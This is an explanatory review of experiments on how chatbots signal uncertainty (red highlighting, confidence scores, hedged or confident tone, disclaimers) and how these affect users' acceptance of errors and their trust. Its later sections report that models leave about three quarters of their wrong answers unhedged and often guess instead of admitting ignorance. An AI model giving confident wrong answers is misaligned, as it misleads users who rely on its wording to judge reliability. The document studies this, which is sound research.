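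For the first two tasks, the researchers gave the model the vehicles' true measurements, so its answers were mostly right and its confidence was high. For the third, they left these measurements out of the participant's first query, and the tool often gave a wrong measurement marked in red.

| Display | Correct choices on the third task (%) | Average queries on the third task |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26 | 2.2 |
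| Red only | 53 | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58 | 3.6 |

The query counts come from the 2023 version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Highlighting at least doubled accuracy, and both improvements were statistically significant. With about 40 people per group, the 32-point gain from red and green highlighting has a margin of error of about 20 points, but even a gain of about 12 points would be useful.

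People with highlighting also checked selectively. Among participants whose first query asked for the full comparison, 2 of 19 without highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question in both the second task, where the answer was right, and the third, where it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so after a right answer and 15 of 31 after a wrong one. Accuracy on the first two tasks stayed high in all groups. The main drawback was that people with highlighting took longer on the third task, and those who saw both colours were also somewhat slower on the first two. People with highlighting rated the tool's reliability and the search experience slightly lower, but not significantly so.

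The conditions were more favourable than in the medical experiment:

| | Villavicencio and colleagues | Spatharioti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool marked | Any word, in shades of red | Measurements only, in one or two colours |
| Confidence on the errors | Not selected for low confidence | Usually low, by design |
| How readers could check | Links and a Google search | Another query to the same tool |
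| Correct on the errors, no highlighting | 48.3% | 26% |
| Correct on the errors, with highlighting | 42.7% | 53% to 58% |

The researchers designed the third task to combine likely errors with low confidence, so the red marks usually appeared in the right place. The marks were also on the numbers that decided the choice. In the medical answers, by contrast, readers had to work out which of many shaded words mattered to a yes/no question.

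Checking was also far more likely to succeed, because the model had the true measurements again from the second query of the third task onwards. Anyone who saw a red mark and asked again would probably get the right figure, whereas a real chatbot might repeat its mistake. Asking again sometimes helped even without this assistance, since all eleven AI users in the first experiment who made four or more queries on the last task got accurate answers. But a person who searches for the order in which regulators approved dupilumab for two diseases may find no clear answer. The car experiment shows that people will act on a well-placed warning when checking is easy, but it has only one error task and doesn't show how often token probabilities would place the warning correctly.

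Highlighting may work better when it is based on something other than token probability. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code, in which highlighting the parts programmers were likely to edit was more effective than highlighting the parts with low token probabilities.

### A model's confidence against its track record

Users also form an opinion of how often a system is right, and that opinion can matter more than the confidence score on a particular answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested this with 1,224 participants, who predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. The AI systems were classifiers, which give a prediction and a confidence score but write no text. Participants made their own prediction, saw the classifier's, and could then change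 their answer.

The researchers varied three things between groups. Participants saw confidence scores either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers told them that the model had been right either 60% or 90% of the time in earlier tests. After 20 predictions, participants learned that it had been right on either 55% or 95% of them. All groups then saw the same 20 new predictions, so any difference in how often they followed them must have come from the scores, the model's reported accuracy before or during the study, or chance.

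The next table gives the effects in this second half as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What was higher | Belief that predictions were right | Final agreement with the model | Switching to the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
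| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not reliably make them follow the predictions more often. Weak evidence suggests that higher scores slightly raised agreement before participants had seen the model's record. The record they saw had the largest effect on behaviour, although it covered only 20 predictions.

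Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also point out that people may switch to a prediction only when their belief in it passes a certain level, so a score could raise belief without changing the decision. The belief ratings may partly reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, because participants rated their belief on the same scale as the score.

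Ignoring the scores may not have hurt participants much, because confidence was only weakly correlated with correctness (0.18 to 0.28) for three of the four classifiers. Each person saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment cannot show how people respond when one system gives high scores to some answers and low scores to others, which is the situation most relevant to a chatbot.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), another experiment with a classifier, participants relied on predictions more when they saw a confidence score above 80%, and seemed to rely on them less when the score was below 60%. Poelitz and colleagues note that these changes in reliance didn't improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. The medical experiment had the same problem, as a score of 87% can give readers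 reason to doubt an answer without helping them find the right one.

Showing users a model's overall error rates can also weaken the effect of individual confidence scores. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants gave high-confidence predictions trust ratings 6.3% higher than low-confidence ones when they saw only the scores. The difference disappeared when they also saw the error rates.

None of these three experiments involved chatbot answers, where users weigh the number against a fluent explanation. But they suggest that someone who has found a chatbot reliable for months may pay little attention to a low confidence score on one answer.

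### Telling readers what to check

A percentage doesn't show readers which parts of an answer are doubtful or how to check them. Highlighted words show only some of the doubtful parts, and not how to check them. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve people read long chatbot answers and marked whatever seemed uncertain. Some doubts concerned a single date or term, but others concerned a whole paragraph or a conflict between sentences. One reader asked why an object already observed in 1054 was "first detected in 1968". Word highlighting is poorly suited to such conflicts because each date may look likely in its own sentence.

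The researchers then built a display that groups doubtful content into a ranked list of things to inspect, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do next. Eighteen people checked long answers using both this display and one with ordinary confidence cues, and could verify only a limited amount. With the new display, they checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. The sample was small, and the researchers were testing their own system. The displays also differed in ranking, explanations and suggested actions all at once, so the study doesn't show which of these helped.

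## Experiments in which a tentative tone changed little

A chatbot can also express doubt through its tone, without a number, a coloured mark or an outright "I'm not sure". Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, examined this kind of doubt in medical advice and found little sign that readers noticed it. In August 2025 they surveyed 115 people, most of whom lived in Germany, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Just under half had asked a chatbot for medical advice before.

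Each participant read 15 short exchanges, three on each of five health problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. An AI service wrote all of them from one prompt, which asked for a mix of accuracy, tone and disclaimers. The researchers judged ten replies right and five wrong, but no clinician checked their judgments. Eight replies were confident and seven were tentative. Seven of the 15 included a disclaimer such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose". Participants rated on seven-point scales whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

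### Ratings of confident and tentative replies

The paper gives results for each reply separately. Averaged by accuracy and tone, they look like this:

| Replies | Number | Chatbot sounds confident (1–7) | Would follow the advice (1–7) | Judged accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident tone | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 74 |
| Right, tentative tone | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 76 |
| Wrong, confident tone | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 17 |
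| Wrong, tentative tone | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 31 |

Denecke and Gabarron conclude that participants generally perceived the chatbot as confident whatever its tone, but this was true only of its correct replies. Confidence ratings for the incorrect replies averaged about 4, the neutral midpoint, again with almost no difference between tones. The ratings differed by about 1.3 points between correct and incorrect replies and by about 0.1 between tones, so participants may have judged how sure the chatbot sounded partly by how good its advice seemed.

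Two of the wrong replies illustrate this. One told a user with heartburn to "just ignore it" because heartburn "is never dangerous". The other put a headache with disturbed vision down to "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Participants rated the first 4.00 for confidence and the second 4.27, although the first was far more emphatic. The first was also so sweeping that 77% of participants judged it inaccurate, and it ended with a disclaimer that may have sounded like doubt.

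Participants were more willing to follow wrong advice when it was tentative, but the study provides very little evidence about how tone affects people's acceptance of planted errors. Each health problem had only one wrong reply, so nobody saw the same kind of error in two tones, and the tentative errors may have been more plausible.

The right replies allow a closer comparison, because each health problem had one in each tone.

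| Health problem | Sounds confident: confident reply | Sounds confident: tentative reply | Would follow: confident reply | Would follow: tentative reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 5.23 | 5.40 | 5.23 | 5.58 |
| Rash | 4.82 | 5.71 | 4.59 | 5.94 |
| Headache | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.26 | 4.88 |
| Heartburn | 5.63 | 5.54 | 5.49 | 5.10 |
| Child's fever | 5.84 | 4.90 | 4.95 | 4.30 |

The tentative reply sounded less confident than the other reply in three pairs and more confident in two. The paired replies also differed in content, and in four of the five pairs only one reply had a disclaimer. These differences could easily have hidden a modest effect of tone.

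The tone labels are doubtful too. One of the "confident" replies begins "This could be a heart attack", and the researchers did not check whether readers perceived the intended tone. In written comments, participants said that words such as "probably" and "maybe" reduced their confidence, which fits poorly with the ratings. However, this finding comes from summaries of the comments by two language models, which no person checked. Everyone also read the replies in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the later ratings.

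### Disclaimers compared with hedges

Unlike a hedge, which casts doubt on one answer, a disclaimer usually warns about the chatbot in general. A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong, though it could still make them more careful overall.

Denecke and Gabarron found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and willingness to seek a second opinion. For replies with disclaimers, between 50.4% and 88.7% of participants said they would seek one. For replies without disclaimers, the highest share was about 88%. The paper gives the lowest share for replies without disclaimers as 40.9%, but it also reports that at most 20.9% of participants were neutral and at most 15.7% disagreed, so at least 63% must have agreed.

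This comparison is biased against the disclaimers. Only one of the seven replies with a disclaimer was wrong, compared with four of the eight without. Because people want a second opinion on advice that seems wrong, this difference could hide a benefit of the disclaimers. The disclaimers' wording also varied, from a bare statement that the chatbot was an AI to a request to see a doctor. The 50.4% was for correct advice about a rash that the researchers intended to be harmless, so a second opinion would have been of little use.

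In the medical search experiment, participants accepted about two thirds of the plainly stated errors even though they had read a general warning at the start, which is stronger evidence that such a warning is not enough. Every participant read the warning, so its own effect is unknown. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that are specific to the symptom and tell the user what to do, such as calling emergency services for chest pain.

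### A randomised test of tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied tone more carefully. Each of their 800 participants saw one image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Most of these explanations contained a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers randomly assigned each explanation one of three tones. The hedged version used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", the neutral one "likely" and "suggests", and the confident one "definitely" and "obvious".

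Tone had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the model's verdict or trusted the model. But compared with the neutral tone, the confident tone lowered their odds of reporting an error in the reasoning by about 39%. For example, if 60% of readers would report an error when the wording is neutral, about 48% would do so when it is confident.

Park and colleagues found that average agreement on a seven-point scale fell from 4.21 for sound reasoning to 3.38 for reasoning with invented details, while a confident tone changed it by less than 0.1. As in the medical survey, people responded much more to content than to tone. But Park and colleagues also show that tone can affect how critically people read without changing their final opinion. Denecke and Gabarron could have missed this effect with the questions they asked.

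These participants were judging moral questions, on which they probably had their own views. The researchers also asked them to look for errors before asking whether they agreed, so they may have read more critically than ordinary users do.

### Two experiments with students

In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do tested hesitant wording on 151 economics students at Hanoi Open University. Their 2026 experiment used one four-option reading question about a passage on Hollywood. The chatbot recommended the wrong option, C, with a misleading explanation. One group of 49 students saw this advice in an assertive tone, and another 30 saw a hesitant version with phrases such as "this isn't entirely clear to me". The other two groups had to answer before seeing the assertive advice.

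| Final answer | Assertive advice (%) | Hesitant advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option (A) | 44.9 | 30.0 |
| Chatbot's wrong option (C) | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Another wrong option (B or D) | 20.4 | 30.0 |

Hesitant wording did not improve accuracy (p = 0.906). The p-value is that high because the researchers tested only for an improvement and the hesitant group did worse. That difference could be due to chance.

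Nguyen and Do suggest that students took hesitation as a sign of humility, which made the chatbot more persuasive. They did not measure how humble or trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and their results offer little support for this explanation. Acceptance of the planted error was only 5 points higher with hesitant advice, with a margin of error of about 22 points. A rise in answers the chatbot had not recommended accounted for about two thirds of the drop in correct answers, which persuasion would not explain.

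The experiment is also too small to contradict the medical search results. A 15-point fall in acceptance, like the one with first-person hedges, is within its margin of error. If the students who doubted the wrong answer guessed among the other three options, such a fall would raise accuracy by only about 5 points, which is also within the margin of error.

The hesitant wording may also have had no overreliance to reduce. In one of the groups that answered first, 40.5% of the 42 students chose C before seeing any advice, compared with 34.7% of the students who received assertive advice immediately. When the 42 students then saw the same advice, the share choosing C rose to 64.3%, so the chatbot could be persuasive. Nguyen and Do raise the possibility that many students who received the advice immediately ignored it. Because the experiment used only one question and one error, the result may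 also depend on how tempting option C was.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a science-learning quasi-experiment in which learners adopted fewer incorrect responses from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. A less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors that contained logical fallacies, but did not lead them to use other resources more. Because this was a quasi-experiment, differences between the groups may explain part of the results. The researchers suggest making expressions of uncertainty more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. In an earlier experiment by Tiffany Li's team, reported by Stevens News, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's errors. Those who met errors averaged 25% to 30%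 on practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those who did not.

### Possible reasons for the different results

Tone most likely did so little in the medical survey because the doubt was too mild. "Probably" and "might" are ordinary words in advice, and readers can pass over them without concluding that the chatbot is unsure. People in the Marvin game relied on answers far more often when they began with a mild phrase such as "I think it's" than with a blunt one. The puzzle-game experiment by Poelitz and colleagues also supports this explanation. People there rated how confident the AI sounded, and an explicit hedge lowered the average rating from 86.5 to 36.3 out of 100 for the same wrong placements. Neither Denecke and Gabarron nor Park and colleagues compared mild doubt with blunt doubt, so the evidence comes from comparing different tasks. The hesitant wording in Hanoi was fairly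 blunt and did not help, but that experiment provides only weak evidence.

The hedge's position in the answer is a less convincing explanation. The hedges in the medical search experiment came first, but Poelitz and colleagues added theirs to the end of a message and they still worked. In the survey's headache reply, "probably" was the second word. Position may matter more in long replies with mixed signals. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models responded to users who had stated something false. When the users were looking for information, 29.4% of the responses mixed correction with affirmation, usually with the affirmation first. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that readers may take such a response as neutral or even as agreement. However, that experiment concerned corrections of the user's own claims. None of the studies in which tone had little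 effect tested the same hedge in different positions.

Hedges can have an effect even when readers can't compare hedged answers with unhedged ones, and the chance to compare doesn't guarantee an effect. The learning chatbot expressed uncertainty every time and still reduced the adoption of errors, while participants in the medical survey saw both tones and it made little difference. Comparison might still make hedges work better, and its absence could have contributed to the result in Park and colleagues' experiment, where each participant saw only one text.

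When readers do compare answers, hedges in the wrong places can cancel out the benefit. This happened when Poelitz and colleagues added hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Among the hedged placements, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for wrong ones and from 87% to 49% for right ones. By the break-even formula, the hedges would help only if more than about 70% of the hedged placements were wrong, and 69% were. The break-even rate is rough because only 13 of the hedged placements were right.

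Perceived risk could override tone if people are cautious about serious symptoms however the chatbot phrases its advice. For all three replies about a child's fever, participants were significantly less willing to follow the advice than to call the chatbot confident. There was no such gap for chest pain, which is at least as alarming, perhaps because advice to call emergency services is safe to follow. The effect of tone did not match the level of risk either. The tentative fever reply sounded less confident than its counterpart, but the tentative chest-pain reply sounded slightly more confident. Denecke and Gabarron could not test the risk explanation properly because they used only one pair of correct replies per problem and did not ask participants how serious they thought each problem was.

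Prior knowledge is probably more important. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most lay people could not answer, while the medical survey used common health problems. Its participants judged the wrong advice inaccurate 58% of the time and accurate 23% of the time, so many may have been able to reject it without a hedge. Self-rated health literacy was unrelated to trust in the replies, but that analysis did not examine whether people with more knowledge were better at rejecting the wrong ones. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know what participants believed before they saw the advice. Nguyen and Do collected first answers, but only from the groups that never saw the hesitant version.

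## What hedging costs in trust and willingness to use the chatbot

A hedge that leads people to reject more wrong answers may also lower their opinion of the chatbot or make them less willing to use it again. This matters to companies, and also to users if they leave a cautious chatbot for a worse one that sounds more certain. Experimental results differ on how large these effects are, partly because researchers use "trust" to mean different things.

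### Beliefs, intentions and acceptance

"Trust" can refer to trust beliefs, which are opinions about the system's competence, honesty (researchers often call this "integrity") and goodwill. It can also refer to the intention to use the system or to acceptance of a particular answer.

Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 experiments published between January 2023 and June 2025 and found no agreed definition of trust. Twelve of the papers did not define it, and the other 21 took their definitions from nine different sources. In the most common definition, used six times, trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals. In the next most common, used four times, it is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Researchers measured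 trust only through participants' self-reports in 24 of the studies, and only through behaviour in two.

These measures often don't change together. In the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered acceptance and intention to use but did not change trust beliefs. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating task, higher confidence scores made people believe the predictions more but not follow them more often. The car shoppers who saw doubtful figures in red made far better choices, but they rated the search tool's reliability about the same as shoppers without the highlighting did, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

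It is also unclear whether people are judging one answer or its source. Researchers studying human writers have handled this distinction more carefully. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, about 1,100 people read a short text containing a number, with or without a statement of its uncertainty, then separately rated how reliable the number was and how trustworthy the writers were. A reader can sensibly trust the number less without thinking less of the person who admitted its weakness. Researchers cannot detect that difference if they ask only about "the system".

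### Advice in a word game

In a 2025 experiment, Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, in which a one-word clue points to several words on a board and players guess which ones. A language model gave advice, and the researchers varied how uncertain it sounded. Trust, satisfaction and performance were all higher with medium uncertainty than with low or high uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

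"Medium" uncertainty probably meant a plain statement rather than a mild hedge. The researchers describe it as "expressed in plain text", and their examples of uncertainty wording are "I'm sure that" and "It could be", which suggests that low uncertainty was a strengthener and high uncertainty a hedge. If so, the experiment doesn't support moderate hedging, because the players did best and were happiest when the advice had neither.

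The penalty for strengtheners is a little surprising, since people in the Marvin game relied on them slightly more than on plain statements. The reason may be that most Codenames clues fit several words, so an adviser who is "sure" claims more certainty than anyone could have, and players learn immediately when a guess is wrong. This would explain a penalty for inaccurate advice better than one for accurate advice, but plain wording had the advantage in both cases.

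The meaning of "best" is also unclear when people trust inaccurate advice more. The wording would have misled them if trust had risen while performance fell, but performance rose too. Trusting a model more can be reasonable even if it is often wrong. Suppose a player working alone picks the right word 25% of the time and the model picks it 50% of the time. A player who always follows the model doubles their score, so trusting it more helps them. The same increase in trust would be harmful on questions where the player does better alone, as people without the chatbot did on the planted errors in the medical search experiment.

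Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often players accepted good suggestions and how often they accepted bad ones. Xu and colleagues' summary ranks the three levels without giving scores, so it shows neither these rates nor the size of the penalty for hedging. The experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, since each level had about 52 people if the groups were equal, and fewer once they were divided further by accuracy. The researchers recommend balanced wording and say that accuracy should come first, especially when the task is hard or the model is weak. They also found in participants' comments that people noticed differences in uncertainty at different levels of accuracy, which the scores did not fully capture.

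### Competence and honesty in the Aalborg experiment

Averaging all trust beliefs into one score can hide opposite changes. Witten (2025), in *How the chatbot earns your Trust*, describes an experiment in which they came apart. Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot, master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark, built a chatbot on ChatGPT that answered in four styles:

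| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | "I'm sure that…" | "I think maybe…" |
| "The system" | "The system has found that…" | "The system may have found that…" |

Twenty-four people each answered 20 yes/no trivia questions, five with each style. Unlike participants in most of the earlier experiments, they typed their own messages to a working chatbot. After sending at least one message, they could also open what the students presented as Google's top search result. The chatbot and the Google result each had a 50% chance of being wrong on any question, and participants got no feedback.

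On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot's competence at 2.75 when it said "I" and sounded unsure, significantly lower than the 3.40 it received in each of the two confident styles. When it attributed the doubt to "the system", its competence rating did not differ significantly from that of any other style, but its integrity rating was significantly lower than with the uncertain "I" (3.03 compared with 3.52).

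Kim and colleagues' ratings of competence and truthfulness changed in the same direction with first-person hedges. Their impersonal hedges are only loosely comparable with the uncertain "system" style, because "The system may have found that", unlike "It's not clear", names a speaker.

People were also significantly more likely to say they had mainly used Google rather than the chatbot with the uncertain "I" than with the confident "system". Those two styles differ in both certainty and pronoun. The difference between the confident and uncertain "I", which vary only in certainty, was borderline (p = 0.050). The styles did not differ significantly in how often people opened the Google result, how many messages they sent or how confident they were in their answers. As in the medical search experiment, where hedges did not increase clicks on links, expressed doubt had a clearer effect on which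 source people said they relied on than on how much they checked.

Participants' reactions to hedging differed in the interviews. One said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately", and others were suspicious of confident answers without support. Another said, "It felt honest when it said 'I'm not sure'". But several dismissed an answer at the first "I think", and some who saw uncertain wording early said it had damaged their trust for the rest of the session. People with little interest in a topic mostly wanted a yes or a no. A company that looked only at the average reaction could choose a style that suits the larger group but loses the smaller one.

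These findings are tentative because the experiment had only 24 participants. The students tested seven outcomes, three trust ratings and four behaviours. The effects on competence and integrity remain significant after correcting for that many tests, but the effect on the preferred source does not. The students also did not record whether each final answer matched the chatbot's, so the experiment shows how wording affects beliefs and reported reliance, but not how often people accept planted errors.

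### Disclaimers and an authoritative style

A company could try to preserve users' trust and willingness to use its chatbot by keeping the answers confident and putting the caution in a separate notice. The notice can protect users only if it changes how they read the answers. In a user study, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, compared how persuasive limitation disclaimers and an authoritative style are.

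Other experiments suggest that disclaimers have little effect on readers' perceptions. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific information written by AI. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text, and only minor effects on how they perceived its authorship. In the first experiment, telling readers about AI's limitations instead of its strengths did not reduce the text's credibility.

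A disclaimer that doesn't make answers less credible lets a company be candid without losing trust, but it also leaves wrong answers as credible as before. These experiments measured perceptions, not acceptance, but many participants in the medical search experiment also accepted planted errors despite a general warning. Disclaimers may do little to reduce trust mainly because readers take so little notice of them.

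### The case for counting lost trust as a cost

The most direct worry is that users will leave a chatbot that keeps saying it is unsure for one that never does, which may look more capable even if it makes more mistakes. People who rate answers for model training also tend to dislike hedges, which gives developers a second reason to reduce them.

This problem appeared on a small scale in the Aalborg experiment. Participants who turned from the chatbot to Google gained nothing on average, because the students had made the Google result wrong just as often. The Google result sounded more certain and carried a familiar name. One participant preferred it because the chatbot had expressed uncertainty and Google never did. Some had not considered that the Google result might be wrong. The setup was artificial, and real search results are usually right more than half the time, but the experiment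 shows that people who lose trust in one source do not necessarily move to a better one.

How much harm switching does depends on where people go. Suppose, as an invented example, that users of a plainly worded chatbot accept 10 wrong answers in every 100. Hedging cuts this to 8 and costs them no correct answers. A less accurate rival would lead them to accept 14. If a share s of users leave for the rival, the average number of accepted errors becomes

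8 × (1 − s) + 14 × s = 8 + 6s

This stays below 10 only if fewer than a third of users leave. If the rival is instead as good as the original chatbot was without hedges, those who leave accept 10 errors, as they did before. The company loses customers, but its users as a group are still better off. Switching therefore hurts users overall only if the rival is worse than the original chatbot without hedges and enough users leave.

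People can also keep using the chatbot but get less out of it. *The guarded engagement loop* proposes that a stronger sense of risk changes people's trust in a language model and how they interact with it, which leads to poorer results. Someone who has become wary might ask only simple questions or not follow up. An experiment cannot detect this if it gives every participant the same questions to ask.

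### The case for counting it as a correction

In the medical search and Aalborg experiments, the chatbot's answers were no better than guesses, so people who became less willing to use it had good reason. The lower competence rating at Aalborg, 2.75 out of 5, was if anything too high.

Leaving out hedges can also reduce trust. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues argue in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) that models' frequent overconfidence undermines their trustworthiness and perceived legitimacy. The betting game partly supports this, since several confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. A company that removes hedges to protect trust may only delay the loss until users discover the mistakes. Yona and colleagues, cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), argue that people can come to trust a system with imperfect knowledge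 as long as it communicates its uncertainty honestly.

But the low trust in these experiments was justified partly by luck. In the Aalborg experiment, people rated the chatbot as more competent in the confident styles, although it was equally inaccurate in all four. They didn't know the error rate and were responding to the wording. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, the same "I think maybe" would probably still have lowered its rating, even though it wouldn't have deserved the loss. A real correction of trust has to be based on evidence of errors, which a randomly placed hedge doesn't provide.

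The argument over what hedging costs is largely about where the hedges fall. The puzzle-game experiment by Poelitz and colleagues tested two placements, and people heeded the hedges in both. The result looks like a correction when hedges appeared only on errors, alongside more precise messages, but like a plain loss when they followed the model's poor estimates of its own uncertainty.

### Evidence that could separate the two

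An experiment could vary the chatbot's accuracy and its hedging independently. If hedging lowers trust only in the inaccurate chatbot, people are correcting an inflated opinion of it, but if trust falls equally in both, they are reacting to how the answer is phrased. Xu and colleagues found that hedged advice scored lower than plain advice at every level of accuracy, which suggests that hedging itself lowers trust. However, this isn't a fair test of good hedging, because a chatbot that is usually right but hedges anyway understates its reliability, and participants who trust it less are believing what it told them.

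A fairer trial would use two equally accurate chatbots, one of which hedges mostly when it is wrong. Participants would use both, find out which answers were right, and then choose one for more questions. If hedging lowers trust mainly by correcting overtrust, users should return to the hedging chatbot once they see that its unhedged answers are reliable. If they still choose the confident one and then accept more of its errors, hedging has a drawback that more accurate wording won't remove. Researchers would also need to let some participants choose before getting any feedback, as people do when they abandon a chatbot after one unhelpful reply.

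Abramson and colleagues say that trust changes as people watch a system succeed and fail, but the trust results here come from short sessions, about half an hour at Aalborg and less in the medical search experiment and the betting game. None of these experiments followed people for weeks. Over a longer period, users might forgive early hedges, or they might tire of hedges and stop reading them.

Research on personal assistants has begun to cover longer periods. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants learn their users' preferences, such as tone or how often to ask for confirmation, over 99 sessions spread across four fictional months. They point out that small mismatches recur and can add up to a burden even when the assistant completes every task, which plausibly explains how an occasional "I'm not sure" could become irritating. But language models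 played the four users, with personalities based on sitcom characters, so the test cannot show when a real person would give up. That would take a study of real users that recorded who stopped using the hedging chatbot, what they used instead, and how many wrong answers they accepted there.

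## How seldom models hedge their wrong answers, and why

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose which answers to hedge. In ordinary use, chatbots produce their own hedges, and recent models do not hedge most of their wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to state their confidence.

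Two of the researchers then sorted the answers by wording. They coded an answer as hedged if it contained a phrase such as "I think" or "might", and as assertive if it contained a word such as "definitely". They put all other answers in a middle level, which included plain statements and answers with mild words such as "likely".

| Form of the question | Wrong answers with a hedge (%) | Correct answers with a hedge (%) |
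|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Key detail missing | 27.3 | 16.4 |
| Both forms together | 24.7 | 11.1 |

Three quarters of the wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive wording, so nearly all the unhedged errors were plain or mildly qualified statements. The first Marvin experiment showed that readers tend to take plain statements as confident.

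### What a user can learn from these hedges

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A user with time to check only a few answers would therefore find more errors by starting with the hedged ones. But only about 17% of answers were hedged, so checking all of them would still miss three quarters of the errors.

The absence of a hedge is much less informative. About 44% of all answers were wrong, and knowing that an answer has no hedge lowers the chance of an error by only 4 percentage points. The AUC, which measures how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. It is this low mainly because neither answer has a hedge in about two thirds of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the wording doesn't distinguish them.

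The 64% figure also depends on how hard the questions were. If w is the share of all answers that are wrong, and a model hedges right and wrong answers at the rates in the table's last row, then

share of hedged answers that are wrong = 24.7w / (24.7w + 11.1(1 − w))

For a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, this comes to about 20%, below both break-even rates from the medical search experiment. The chatbot would have to be wrong on about 17% of all questions for first-person hedges to help, and on about 25% for impersonal ones. These thresholds are rough, and a more accurate model might place its hedges better than these five did.

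When a question left out a needed detail, such as the chief's name, the models usually answered as if the question were clear. They asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. Yet they did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often than on the complete questions, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

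Several choices in the study probably affected the rates. Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and used the lowest available reasoning settings. Fourteen questions referred to answer options the models never saw, which raised the error rate. The two raters who coded the hedges agreed only moderately on the wording at first, then reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring it again.

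### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that does not know an answer can also decline to give one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures how often models do this with a benchmark of difficult factual questions. When the firm introduced it, Artificial Analysis (2025) described 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" covers the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

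hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised test, reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. When these two models don't know an answer, they usually say so or give a partial answer.

The most accurate model can still give more wrong answers than a less accurate one. Of the models that Artificial Analysis lists there, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54, combined with its hallucination rate, implies that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Leaving partial answers aside, roughly one in four of the answers Fable 5.1 gave was wrong, against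 one in fourteen for Carbon. People who can check answers may prefer Fable 5.1 because it gives more correct ones, but others may be better off with Carbon.

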